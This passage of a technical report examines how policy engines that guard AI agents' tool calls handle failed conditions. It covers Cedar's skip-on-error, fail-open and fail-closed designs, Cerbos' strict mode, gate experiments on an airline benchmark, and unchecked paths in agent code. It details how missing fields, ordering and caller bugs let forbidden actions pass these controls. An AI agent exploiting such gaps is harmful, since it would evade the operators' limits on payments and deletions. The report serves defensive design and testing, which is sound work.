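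AgentSpec's bank-transfer rule, with its guard `!is_to_family_member`, has the opposite effect. If the predicate returns false because the recipient is missing or the lookup fails, the rule fires and the user has to confirm the transfer. The toolkit instead substitutes false for the result of the whole condition, including the "not" in `ne`. Substituting false before the negation therefore blocks the action, while substituting it afterwards lets the action through.

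A predicate that returns false on failure disables a rule that uses it without a negation, so the same function can need different failure values in different rules. Suppose the bank adds a rule that stops loans to family members and reuses `is_to_family_member` without the exclamation mark. A failed lookup then disables the loan rule but still triggers a question about the transfer, and no single failure value makes both rules fire.

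Micro Focus Access Manager, an older product for controlling users' access, has a "Result on Condition Error" setting that lets the administrator choose whether a condition counts as true or false when its evaluation fails. Micro Focus' *Result on Condition Error Value* warns that the wrong choice can make a policy wrongly allow or deny a request. For a positive condition, the policy applies its action after an error if the setting is True and skips the action if it is False. A rule that denies large refunds therefore needs True, and a rule that permits small ones needs False.

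Micro Focus acknowledges that "if not" conditions make the logic harder to follow, especially when a policy combines several groups of conditions. For policies that give unexpected results, it suggests rewriting them with only positive conditions and one group of conditions per rule. This makes the right setting easier to work out, but the administrator still has to choose it based on what the rule does.

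Rego has two ways to express "is not admin", and they differ only when the field is missing:

| Condition | `agent_id` is "admin" | `agent_id` is "guest" | `agent_id` is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `input.agent_id != "admin"` | false | true | undefined |
| `not input.agent_id == "admin"` | false | true | true |

The keyword `not` turns both false and undefined into true, whereas `!=` needs a value to compare. A restrictive rule meant to stop unidentified agents should therefore use `not`. Open Policy Agent's documentation introduces the keyword `if` with `deny if input.token != "secret"`. A policy author who copies this syntax example gets a rule that denies a request with a wrong token but not one without a token.

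In a permissive rule, `not` has the opposite effect. Octopus Deploy gives the example of a video shop that allows a rental if `not input.member.membership.fees_outstanding` holds, so a customer whose record lacks that field may rent. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Reference*, `not obj.foo.bar.baz` is true if `foo`, `bar` or `baz` does not exist, so renaming `membership` in the input would let every customer with unpaid fees rent.

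Octopus Deploy considers this default acceptable for most policies but recommends the function `object.get` for security flags. The function returns a specified value when a field is missing, so the rule can distinguish "absent" from "false". Rules that limit an agent's payments need the same care, because a missing field can cost money.

The difference also affects lists. Suppose the refund tool accepts several refunds at once, and the shop wants to allow the call only if none exceeds 500. One way to write this is to define a rule for the bad case and negate it:

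```
any_large if {
    some refund in input.refunds
    refund.amount > 500
}

allow if not any_large
```

Another is to require that every refund is small:

```
allow if {
    every refund in input.refunds {
        refund.amount <= 500
    }
}
```

With complete data, these two patterns are logically equivalent, as Octopus Deploy says, and so is a third that collects the violations and checks that there are none. But if one refund in the list has no amount and the others are small, `any_large` is undefined, `not` turns it into true, and the engine allows the call. The pattern that collects violations also allows it, because a refund without an amount never enters the collection. The version with `every` does not allow it, because Open Policy Agent specifies that the whole statement is undefined if its condition fails for any element. For permissive rules, `every` is therefore safer when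 data may be missing.

Moving the `not` inside the loop makes the rule wrong even with complete data. The condition `some refund in input.refunds` followed by `not refund.amount > 500` is true if at least one refund is 500 or less, so a call with refunds of 100 and 900 would pass.

Cedar's negations preserve errors. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post on mistakes in policies, describes a `permit` for all network connections and a `forbid` that protects an administrative endpoint:

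```
forbid(
    principal,
    action == Action::"Connect",
    resource == Endpoint::"AdminEndpoint"
) unless {
    context.viaAdminNetwork == true
};
```

The keyword `unless` negates the condition, so the policy should stop every connection to the endpoint that does not come through the administrators' network. But in this example, the application sets `viaAdminNetwork` only for connections that do come through that network and omits it otherwise. Cedar therefore raises an error for every connection that the policy should stop. It skips the `forbid`, and the `permit` allows the connection. The policy evaluates without an error only for connections from the administrators' network, which it exempts.

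One Cloud Please suggests always setting the field, or checking first that it exists:

```
context has "viaAdminNetwork" && context.viaAdminNetwork == true
```

If the field is missing, the check for the field before `&&` (Cedar's "and") is false. Cedar then skips the rest, the whole condition is false, and the `forbid` applies. The check has to come first because otherwise Cedar would read the missing field before testing for it.

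### Three truth values and the order of evaluation

Instead of choosing true or false for a failed condition, an engine can keep a third value, "unknown", and calculate with it. The American logician Stephen Kleene defined truth tables for this purpose:

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
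| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | true | unknown | **true** |
| unknown | false | **false** | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

| A | not A |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| false | true |
| unknown | unknown |

If false is 0, unknown is ½ and true is 1, then "A and B" is the smaller of the two numbers, "A or B" is the larger, and "not A" is 1 − A. The tables give "unknown" only when the unknown part could change the result. For example, "unknown or true" is true whether the unknown part turns out to be true or false.

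A result of true or false under Kleene's tables therefore stays correct when the missing data becomes available. Clause 5.2 doesn't guarantee this. The toolkit's condition `agent_id ne "admin"` is false while the field is missing but becomes true if the agent turns out to be "guest". The result can also change with Rego's `not`. The expression `not input.agent_id == "admin"` is true while the field is missing but becomes false if the agent is "admin".

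Kleene's tables use only the truth values of a condition's parts, so they can return unknown more often than necessary. If the amount is missing, "the amount is above 500 or at most 500" comes out as unknown, although it is true of every number. When a guard's final value is unknown, the engine must still either allow the action or stop it.

Some databases calculate with a third value in this way. In Neo4j, an ordering comparison with null, its marker for a missing value, always returns null. Cedar handles errors differently because it evaluates "and" and "or" from left to right. It skips the second part of an "and" if the first is false, and the second part of an "or" if the first is true. If the first part raises an error, Cedar stops and returns the error, so its results differ from Kleene's in the two cells in bold.

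Cedar's documentation has a policy that permits access under this condition:

```
principal.name == "superuser" ||
principal.jobLevel > 8
```

In its example, an employee called Rick has an attribute `firstName` instead of `name`, and his job level is the text `"admin"`. The first comparison fails because `name` is missing. If somebody corrects the attribute's name, the second comparison fails because it needs a number. If `name` were still missing but Rick's job level were 9, the second comparison would be true, and so would Kleene's "or". Cedar would never reach that comparison, so the policy would fail and not give Rick access.

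In a restrictive rule, the same behaviour can let an action through. Suppose the shop forbids refunds that are not in euros or that exceed 500:

```
context.input.currency != "EUR" || context.input.amount > 500
```

If the agent proposes a refund of 900 and the call has no currency, the currency comparison, which comes first, raises an error, and Cedar ignores the `forbid`. If the amount comparison came first, it would be true for 900, so Cedar would skip the currency comparison and deny the refund. The order matters even though "A or B" and "B or A" mean the same in ordinary logic.

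Two separate `forbid` policies, one for the currency and one for the amount, avoid this dependence on order. An error in one does not prevent the other from applying. Rego authors write alternatives in this way as a matter of course, because Rego combines several rules with the same name by "or":

```
deny if input.currency != "EUR"
deny if input.amount > 500
```

If the currency is missing, the first rule is undefined, but the second still denies the refund of 900. This matches Kleene's logic, in which "unknown or true" is true.

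The difference between Cedar's "and" and Kleene's matters most under a negation. Suppose the shop forbids refunds `unless` a supervisor has approved them and the amount is at most 500. The agent proposes a refund of 900 in a call with no approval field. Under Kleene's tables, "unknown and false" is false, so the exception does not apply and the `forbid` stops the refund. Cedar raises an error at the missing approval field and ignores the `forbid`, so the `forbid` does not stop the refund.

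Left-to-right evaluation can also hide a mistake for a long time. One Cloud Please gives the example of a policy that permits logins from a company's primary site, or from anywhere for an emergency account. The policy misspells the emergency attribute as `isBreakGlasEntity`, with one "s" missing. For logins from the primary site, the first part of the "or" is true, so Cedar skips the misspelt part and no error occurs. The policy fails only when somebody tries to use the emergency account from another site.

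## What happens to the decision when a rule fails with an error

When a guard raises an error, the policy engine has no result for that rule but must still decide whether the agent may act. It can skip the rule and decide using the others, block the action, or let the action proceed. Cedar's engine skips the rule, while Microsoft designed its toolkit to block the action. Some other products let the operator choose.

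### Cedar's decision algorithm

Cedar evaluates every policy separately and then combines the results. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine evaluates a single policy in these steps:

1. It compares the principal, action and resource of the request with the policy's scope. If one of them does not match, the result is false. Cedar's design rules out errors in this step.
2. If all three match, it evaluates the `when` and `unless` conditions in order.
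3. If a condition raises an error, the engine skips the remaining conditions and the result is "error".
4. If no condition raises an error, the result is true when every `when` condition is true and every `unless` condition is false. Otherwise, the result is false.

The engine then combines the results. If any `forbid` policy is true, the decision is Deny. Otherwise, the decision is Allow if any `permit` policy is true and Deny if none is.

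Cedar skips a policy that ends in an error, so the decision is the same as if the policy had been false. Cedar calls this skip-on-error. The error affects only the rest of the response, which lists the determining policies (those that led to the decision) and, as diagnostics, the policies that failed, with details of each error.

Suppose the online shop lets its agent use every tool but forbids refunds above 500:

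```
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 };
```

The agent proposes a refund of 900, and the amount arrives as text. The `permit` has no scope restrictions or conditions, so it is true. The scope of the `forbid` also matches, but its condition compares text with a number, so the result is "error". Since a `permit` is true and no `forbid` is, Cedar returns Allow. The response gives the `permit` as the determining policy and lists the `forbid` among the errors. The shop pays out 900 unless the program that called Cedar reads that list.

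Cedar's security page guarantees a denial if even one `forbid` evaluates to true. The refund of 900 doesn't break this guarantee, because the `forbid` never evaluated to true. The page also lists skip-on-error among the behaviours developers must understand to write correct policies.

A single `permit` rule for refunds of up to 500 would have protected the shop, because the default deny would have applied when the comparison failed.

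### Skip, deny or proceed

The table shows what happens to refunds of 900 and 100 when the rule that limits refunds fails with an error. The restrictive rule denies refunds above 500, and everything else is allowed. The permissive rule allows refunds up to 500, and everything else is denied.

| Response to the error | Restrictive rule fails | Permissive rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the rule | 900 **allowed**, 100 allowed | 900 denied, 100 denied |
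| Deny the action | 900 denied, 100 denied | 900 denied, 100 denied |
| Proceed with the action | 900 **allowed**, 100 allowed | 900 **allowed**, 100 allowed |

If the only permissive rule fails with an error, skipping the rule and denying the action have the same effect. If there are several permissive rules, the two differ because another one can still allow the action after the engine skips the broken rule. Skipping a broken restrictive rule has the same effect as letting the action proceed, unless another restrictive rule stops it.

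A more selective response is to treat a policy that fails with an error as false if it is a `permit` and as true if it is a `forbid`. In Cedar, changing a `permit` from false to true can only turn a denial into an approval, and the same change to a `forbid` can only turn an approval into a denial. With these substitutions, an error can never lead the engine to allow an action that it would have denied if every guard had worked. Skip-on-error in effect treats both kinds of policy as false, which is cautious for a `permit` but not for a `forbid`.

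This method also blocks fewer actions than denying after every error. Suppose one `permit` lets supervisors issue refunds but fails because it reads a missing field, while another lets all support staff issue refunds up to 500 and evaluates without error. A refund of 100 goes ahead under the second `permit`, but an engine that denies after any error would block it.

### The argument for skipping a broken policy

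Cedar's designers considered denying a request whenever any policy raises an error. They rejected this because an application that works with 100 policies might deny every request if the 101st has an error. Cedar instead skips the policy that fails and decides using the other 100. The designers also consider skipping more flexible, since an application can read the diagnostics and make a different decision.

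Under the rejected design, a faulty policy could block only requests within its scope. One for the refund tool, for example, could block refunds but not web searches. To block every request, the 101st policy would need a scope that matches everything and a condition that always fails. Administrators do write policies that cover all actions, for instance to require a recent login, and renaming a field that such a policy depends on would then stop every agent in the company.

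The option of reading the diagnostics leaves the protection to the application. One Cloud Please, whose example of an administrative endpoint ended in a wrongly allowed connection, suggests that developers might override an Allow if the response contains errors. Done for every error, this brings back the problem with the 101st policy. But the diagnostics identify the failed policies, so the application can look up whether each one is a `permit` or a `forbid`:

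```
if decision == Allow and any failed policy is a forbid:
    decision = Deny
```

This gives the same decisions as treating a failed `forbid` as true. A failed `permit` no longer affects other permissions, and a failed `forbid` blocks only requests within its scope. The 101st policy can still block every request if it is a `forbid` whose scope covers them all, but then the engine cannot determine which requests the policy should have blocked.

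An outage at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to servers and databases, shows how disruptive a skipped permission can be. StrongDM released a global policy to stand in for hand-written policies at customers who had switched policies off. Because of an incomplete synchronization function, some customers' systems received the policy without the data records it referred to, so the policy did not apply and those systems denied connections. This was the safe way to fail, but it cut those customers off from their own infrastructure. StrongDM rolled back its central servers and later forced every customer system to download its policies and data again.

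### The argument for denying the action

Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), the toolkit's design decision of 10 April, accepts this kind of disruption. It requires the engine to fail closed whether it evaluates one list of rules, searches for policies folder by folder or consults an external policy engine. The toolkit has no setting that makes it fail open.

Microsoft concedes that a bad regular expression or a misconfigured external engine will block legitimate actions until someone fixes it. It argues that these denials are immediate and visible, so people correct the cause quickly, while errors that let actions through may go unnoticed. It also wants an approval to mean that the engine evaluated the rules. Failing open would also be a security risk, because anyone able to cause errors could remove the controls.

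A simple calculation shows where the two positions differ. Let *p* be the share of failed checks in which the action should have been blocked, *L* the loss from each such action if it goes ahead, and *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate action. If *n* checks fail before somebody repairs the rule, the expected costs are:

- *n* × *p* × *L* if the engine lets the actions through
- *n* × (1 − *p*) × *B* if it blocks them

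Suppose the shop handles 100 refunds a day. Three of them should be blocked and would cost 900 each if paid, while each wrongly blocked refund costs 10 in staff time. When the rule fails, letting every refund through costs 3 × 900 = 2,700 a day, and blocking every refund costs 97 × 10 = 970. Microsoft argues that the two policies also differ in how long the error goes unnoticed. If staff notice blocked refunds within a day but take 30 days to find an error that silently lets refunds through, blocking costs 970 in total and letting them through costs 81,000.

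Cedar's argument applies when *p* is small and *n* is large. If the faulty policy covers thousands of web searches an hour and hardly any of them should be blocked, denying them all stops many legitimate searches and prevents almost no harm. Neither document reports how often rules fail or how long repairs take, so operators have to use their own numbers in the calculation. For a rule that limits payments or deletions, *L* is usually large enough that denying is the better choice.

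Microsoft's prediction of quick repairs also depends on somebody recognising the denial as a fault. That is less certain with an agent, which may report any denial to its user as a permissions problem. When Jinno, a developer at the Japanese company Classmethod, tested an agent with Cedar policies, the agent responded to a correct denial by telling him that he might lack permission to delete the record. A user who gets this answer because of a broken rule may give up. The toolkit's denial therefore has to give a policy evaluation error as its reason, and the log message must include a snapshot of the data the engine was checking. Operators can then find the broken rule without waiting for a complaint.

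### Failed backends in Microsoft's draft specification

The toolkit can pass an action to an external policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent or Cedar, if none of its own YAML rules matches. Microsoft calls such an engine a backend. Two clauses in the draft specification of May 2026 appear to require different decisions when a backend fails.

Under clause 14.3, when a backend returns a result with an error message, the toolkit must skip that backend and try the next one. If all backends return errors, the toolkit must apply the default action, which is "allow" unless the author has changed it. Clause 16.1 requires a denial if the engine encounters an unhandled exception, and its examples include errors in communicating with external backends. It also prohibits the engine from allowing an action when the engine cannot determine whether the action is permitted.

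Suppose the shop keeps its refund limit in Open Policy Agent and has left the toolkit's default at "allow". The agent proposes a refund of 900 while Open Policy Agent is unreachable. The adapter, the piece of code that connects the toolkit to the backend, can handle the timeout in two ways:

| What the adapter does | Clause that applies | Decision on the refund |
|---|---|---|
| catches the timeout and returns an error message | 14.3 | default action, here **allowed** |
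| lets the exception reach the engine | 16.1 | denied |

This reading makes the clauses compatible, because 14.3 covers errors that a backend returns as data and 16.1 covers uncaught exceptions. But it makes the decision depend on a programming detail in the adapter. It also fits badly with the prohibition in 16.1, since an engine whose only backend has failed can't determine whether the refund is permitted. The April design decision is a further difficulty, because it lists backend timeouts among the errors that must lead to a denial. The draft does not specify which clause takes precedence. An operator can find out how an installed version behaves by disconnecting the backend in a test environment and proposing a refund of 900.

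A default of deny removes the danger when there is only one backend, but it may not when there are two. Suppose Open Policy Agent enforces the refund limit and a second backend checks only whether the shop is open. If Open Policy Agent returns an error, the toolkit follows clause 14.3 and sends the request to the second backend, which allows any refund during opening hours. The toolkit accepts the first result that isn't an error, so it never applies the default.

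Cedar is also difficult to use as a backend because it can return a decision and errors together. If the adapter discards the errors, the toolkit accepts an Allow that resulted from skipping a failed `forbid`. If the adapter copies them into the result's error field, the toolkit ignores Cedar's whole answer under clause 14.3, even a Deny from another `forbid` that evaluated without error. The adapter can avoid both problems by keeping every Deny, changing an Allow with a failed `forbid` to a Deny, and leaving the error field empty in these cases.

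### Strict evaluation in Cerbos

Cerbos, an authorization product with ALLOW and DENY rules, has moved from skipping errors towards denying actions. Until version 0.55, it treated a condition that raised an error as not satisfied. Olivier (2026), in *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0*, considers this safe for an ALLOW rule but writes that with a DENY rule, the broken expression "quietly widens access instead of narrowing it".

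Cerbos (2026) first planned to treat a failed condition in a DENY rule as true. It announced this change for the next version in its notes for version 0.54 (20 July 2026). Failed conditions in ALLOW rules would presumably have continued to count as false, so the plan matched the two cautious assumptions described above. Cerbos warned that the change would break policies that relied on the old behaviour. To help users prepare, version 0.54 logs each error and adds it to the request's audit entry, which contains the error even if an administrator turns off the log messages.

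Version 0.55, released on 13 August, instead has a strict mode that is off by default. Operators turn it on with `strictEvaluation: true`. Without that setting, an upgraded installation still ignores DENY rules whose conditions fail with an error, so operators who expected the change announced in July have to enable strict mode.

Strict mode also goes further than the original plan. According to the notes for version 0.55 (Cerbos, 2026), the engine denies an action if any condition affecting it fails with an error, with no exception for ALLOW rules. Read literally, the notes mean that strict mode denies a refund when one ALLOW rule covering it fails with an error, even if another ALLOW rule would grant it.

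Cerbos denies only the actions that depend on the failed expression, which limits the damage that worried Cedar's designers. Its policies can define variables, which are named expressions that several conditions share. If a variable causes an error, Cerbos denies only actions whose conditions use it. For example, if a shop's variable for the refund amount fails, the agent can still search the catalogue. Cerbos can also assign a derived role to a user if a condition holds. If evaluating that condition causes an error, Cerbos denies the actions of rules that name the role, as well as actions whose conditions read the user's list of derived roles.

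Before enabling strict mode, operators can run their existing tests with `cerbos compile --strict-evaluation`. Olivier points out that a test fails if strict mode would make the policy deny an action it should allow, so the author can correct the expression before customers notice. The tests find only errors that their data triggers. The log entries from version 0.54 also cover errors from real requests.

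The same release includes a newer version of CEL, the expression language that Cerbos uses for conditions. The new version is stricter about access to unknown fields, so a condition that used to evaluate without an error may fail after the upgrade. If that condition belongs to a DENY rule and strict mode is off, the rule stops blocking. Olivier recommends checking policies in a staging environment before upgrading.

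### Gates that fail open in an airline benchmark

Some developers deliberately let actions through when a check crashes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied what they call gates, small programs that check a tool call before it changes a database. A gate is a function

*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}.

The gates make no changes and don't use a language model. They run in a fixed order, and the first one that rejects the call stops it and sends the agent a reason. If none rejects it, the call goes ahead. In this report's terms, the gates are restrictive rules with a default of allow.

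The definition gives a gate two outcomes, but a gate can also raise an exception. When it does, the software records the error and allows the call. Reddy and colleagues chose this behaviour so that faults in the gates would not cause new wrongful blocks.

They tested the gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The agent receives written instructions on matters such as which bookings it may cancel, but the airline's tools don't enforce them. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any booking that exists. In 78% of the failures they observed, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

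Four gates enforced some of the instructions. They checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the fare rules, whether the agent was trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it had read a record before changing it. The researchers ran 50 tasks five times each, with and without the gates, and counted a run as successful if the final state was correct. The benchmark scores a run by replaying its actions in a fresh environment without gates, so the researchers removed the rejected calls from the record before scoring. They then repeated the experiment with gpt-4o-mini 15 times per task, with different random seeds.

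| Model | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, repetition | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The improvement with gpt-4o-mini came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent. Its estimated probability of succeeding in all five runs of a task averaged 8.0% without gates and 26.0% with them. The result for the stronger gpt-5.2 is less certain, because the lower end of the interval is close to zero and the researchers did not repeat that test.

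These numbers show that blocking forbidden calls can help an agent finish its task, but not that failing open was the better choice. Reddy and colleagues don't report how often a gate crashed or compare the two failure modes. They describe the gates as a deterministic guarantee that a known forbidden change will not happen, but in a fail-open design this guarantee holds only if the gate runs without an exception.

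Their audit does support the concern about wrongful blocks. They compared each rejected call with the benchmark's correct solution and counted the block as false if the solution contained that call. The audit covered the four gates and a fifth that they had tried, which concerned basic economy fares:

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 |
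| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 |

About a fifth of the 320 rejections were false, and nearly two thirds of those came from the baggage gate. The gates had rejected these calls as programmed, so their conditions were wrong. Removing the baggage gate from the set of five raised success by 3 percentage points, while removing the cancellation gate lowered it by 2.

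The differences between the gates suggest that a single failure mode is too coarse for all of them. A crash in the cancellation gate could let through a cancellation that the airline cannot easily undo. A wrongful block by the baggage gate would more often delay a legitimate change. The audit doesn't settle the choice for either gate, because it covers only rejected calls. Settling it would also require *p* from the calculation above, the share of violations among all the calls a gate checks.

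Wrongful denials can do more harm with an agent than with a person, who would ask for help after a few attempts. In one task, gpt-4o-mini kept proposing calls that a gate rejected, and it failed all five runs. In the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools enforce the rules themselves, a bug in a gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. Successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, which could be due to chance.

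The evidence for the gates comes from one airline benchmark, and the researchers wrote the gates from the same policy they used for testing. They also note that part of the gain may come from the reasons the gates sent to the agent. This matters for a fail-closed system because an agent can't use a message that a check has crashed to correct its call. The agent should then stop and notify an operator instead of trying variations of the same call.

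### Error settings in Strands Agents and Merge

Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, lets developers choose what happens after certain errors. Its Cedar integration checks each tool call inside the agent's own process. Before Cedar can evaluate the policies, one function identifies the user and another can add data such as the user's role. Jinno (2026), in *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, describes the setting `on_error`, which applies if either function raises an exception:

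| `on_error` | Effect |
|---|---|
| `throw` (default) | passes the exception on to the application |
| `deny` | blocks the tool call |
| `proceed` | allows the tool call |

Suppose the shop's function looks up the employee's role in a database that is temporarily down. With `proceed`, a refund of 900 goes ahead, even though the `forbid` rule on large refunds doesn't use the role and could have blocked it. With `throw`, the result depends on how the application handles the exception. Jinno recommends `deny` for authorization.

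The setting doesn't cover a function that runs normally but can't identify the user. In that case, according to Strands Agents' documentation, the integration denies all tool calls. But if a developer leaves out the function, the integration treats everyone as the same anonymous user, and the policies apply to that user.

According to Jinno, a call is rejected if Cedar hits an evaluation error, whatever the value of `on_error`. This is stricter than Cedar's own algorithm, which skips the failed policy and may return Allow. To reject the call in that case, the integration has to read the diagnostics and override the decision. Jinno may instead mean failures of the whole Cedar engine, and his published test runs don't include a policy that fails during evaluation. Developers can test the integration with a general `permit` and a `forbid` that reads a missing field. If the tool runs, the integration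 ignores the diagnostics.

When an operator changes the policies of a running agent, the integration checks the new policy file. If the check fails, it raises an exception and keeps the old policies. A syntax error therefore doesn't stop the agent or remove its existing restrictions, but any new restriction in the file doesn't take effect until somebody corrects the error.

Customers of Merge's Agent Handler, a service that connects agents to other companies' software, write guardrails in plain English, such as a ban on sharing information about a confidential project. An AI model decides whether a tool call violates them. According to Merge's *AI guardrails*, if the model is unreachable or returns no verdict on a guardrail, the call continues and the log marks the check as an evaluation failure rather than a pass. Merge calls this a deliberate trade-off, which keeps the agent running during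 an outage but weakens the protection.

The separate label fixes part of the problem with silent errors, because an operator can distinguish a call that passed the check from one that went unchecked, and can look for guardrails that keep failing. But the information arrives after the call has gone out, and the operator can't recall an email with confidential project data. Merge uses one request to send the model all the guardrails that apply to a call, so a single outage can disable them all.

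The label also doesn't cover cases where the model is unsure whether a call violates a guardrail. The model then answers "no" and the call continues as an ordinary pass. For data that must never leave the company, Merge advises customers to use a rule that blocks fixed types of data or text patterns, because such rules work without the model.

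## Bugs in the evaluator and in the code that calls it

A correct rule can fail even if it has loaded properly and every field of the tool call has the expected name and type. The evaluator, the part of the policy engine that computes a guard's value, may have a bug, or the engine may return the right decision to a program that misreads or discards it. In both cases, the shop's refund of 900 goes ahead, and editing the rule doesn't help because the fault is in code that the rule's author may never have seen.

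### Defects inside the evaluator

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has a policy engine that can deny shell commands by their opening words. In the pull request (a proposed code change) *Fix(policy): fix commandPrefix matching by preserving spaces and hyphens in regex patterns*, Famous077 reported that such rules silently failed to match. The agent could therefore run `git branch -d`, which deletes a repository branch, despite a rule against it. Famous077 attributed the failure to the step that converts the opening words into a regular expression. That step put escape characters before spaces and hyphens, and the resulting pattern did not match the engine's text version of the command. The proposed fix leaves both characters unescaped. The pull request was never merged, so this is one contributor's diagnosis, and the project may have solved the problem another way.

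An operator may also not do what its name suggests. Suppose an evaluator written in Python implements its `in` operator with Python's own `in`. Given the list `["EUR", "USD"]`, Python checks whether the value is one of the entries, but given the string `"EUR, USD"`, it checks whether the value is a substring, and the empty string is a substring of every string. A permissive rule that gives the currencies as a string would then allow a refund with an empty currency field. When the evaluator loads a rule, it should reject any right-hand side of `in` that isn't a list.

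Versions of an engine written in different programming languages can give different results when comparing two whole numbers. JavaScript stores ordinary numbers in floating-point form, which cannot represent every whole number above 2⁵³. It rounds 9007199254740993 down to 9007199254740992, while Python stores both exactly. If a rule allows payments to an account with the first number, an engine in JavaScript also allows payments to an account with the second. Storing account numbers as text avoids this, and differential testing can reveal such differences.

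Evaluators often limit how much text they search and for how long, because a tool call can contain a whole file and some regular expressions are very slow on certain texts. Suppose an evaluator searches only the first 10,000 characters of a file for passwords. If the only password comes later, the guard evaluates to false and no error occurs. An evaluator that stops after a second and returns "no match" has the same defect. Neither evaluator has finished the check, so each should report an evaluation error, which a fail-closed engine turns into a denial. Some regular-expression engines, such as the one in Go's standard library, guarantee that search time grows at most in proportion to the length of the text.

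Caching decisions can apply an approval to the wrong call. If the engine stores decisions by user and tool, its approval of a refund of 100 also covers a later refund of 900. If it keeps old entries after the rules change, a new deny rule has no effect until they expire. The engine therefore has to store each decision with the rule version and every value the guards read. This is difficult when guards depend on the time of day or the number of previous calls. Caching only compiled patterns is safer because they are the same for every call.

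### Exceptions, timeouts and unexpected answers

The calling code passes the proposed action to the policy engine and acts on the decision. Suppose the shop's orchestrator does it like this:

```
try:
    decision = engine.evaluate(call, timeout=2)
except Exception:
    decision = "allow"

if decision != "deny":
    run(call)
```

If the engine crashes or takes longer than two seconds, the `except` branch turns the failure into an approval, even if the engine itself is fail-closed. The last two lines have a separate fault. They run the call unless the decision is exactly `"deny"`, so an empty answer, `"Deny"` with a capital letter, or a verdict that asks for human approval would let the refund through.

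The repaired version denies after an exception and runs the call only after an explicit approval:

```
try:
    decision = engine.evaluate(call, timeout=2)
except Exception as error:
    log(error)
    decision = "deny"

if decision == "allow":
    run(call)
```

An answer the programmer didn't foresee now blocks the refund. A verdict that requires human approval still needs its own branch, because otherwise the code would block the call without requesting that approval.

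*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a similar comparison in STORM, a system that writes long articles. STORM asks a language model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests either "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. STORM also rejects the topic if the request raises an exception, so the function fails closed on exceptions but open on unexpected replies. Accepting only the exact reply "Yes." would fix the handling of unexpected replies.

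### Ignored decisions and unchecked paths

A program can also call the policy engine correctly and then not use the result. Weng and colleagues found this in Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser. In their tests, its policy engine denied a click in every run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the decision. A log of the engine's decisions would not have revealed the bug. The fix is for the function that performs an action to check the decision itself, so that no action can run without approval.

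Sometimes only some routes to a tool include the check. The personal assistant Khoj has a route that skips its authorization check. In ten trials with a real model, this gap had no consequences only because the model refused or ignored the harmful request eight times and answered in the wrong format twice. SWE-agent, a coding agent, limits the model to one action per reply but enforces the limit for only one of the reply formats it accepts. In GPT Researcher, an earlier security fix added a filter to two components that display text but missed a third. Putting the check in a single function that every route must use prevents such omissions, including in new routes.

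Calling code can also block an action that the rules allow. In Gemini CLI, the agent leaves planning mode by calling a tool named `exit_plan_mode`. If a user's policy allowed this tool, the program correctly skipped the confirmation step. *fix(core): handle policy ALLOW for exit_plan_mode* (backnotprop, 2026) explains that this step also created the record of approval. The tool therefore found no record and reported a rejection. Google's developers merged the fix on 12 March 2026. The program had stored one decision in two places and updated only one of them. If it had treated a missing record as approval, the same mistake could have let an unapproved action through.

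### Expected and implemented checks in 40 agent systems

Such defects are hard to find by searching the code because a missing check leaves nothing to search for. Weng and colleagues therefore first worked out what each program should check, without looking at its code, and then compared that with what the program does check. They studied 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, with 13.4 million lines of code in total. They found 496 LLM call sites in these systems, places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply.

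They call the set of conditions around a call site its contract. For a model that judges whether a tool call is permissible, the contract might require that a policy exists before the request, that the prompt asks for one of three verdicts, and that the program treats no other reply as approval. Four LLM agents, all based on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, reconstructed and compared the contracts:

1. The specification agent read the code and described what the call site has to achieve, without mentioning how the program does it.
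2. The derivation agent saw only this description. It listed the constraints that the call site needs and had to justify each one with a concrete failure that would occur without it.
3. The extraction agent saw only the code and listed the constraints that the program implements.
4. The comparison agent received the description and both lists, and gave a verdict on every expected constraint.

This separation matters because someone who reads the code before deciding what it should check may overlook the same things as its programmer. Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgments. They reviewed all of the work for most steps and samples of it for the two largest. Those who reviewed the descriptions and the expected constraints could not see the code either. The reviewers' agreement ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement.

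The comparison covered 2,699 expected constraints:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of expected constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | the program enforces the constraint as required | 37% |
| Partial | it does so only for some values, conditions or paths | 39% |
| Missing | it has nothing that corresponds to the constraint | 15% |
| Conflicting | it permits what the constraint forbids | 5% |
| Misplaced | it enforces the constraint too late or too weakly | 4% |

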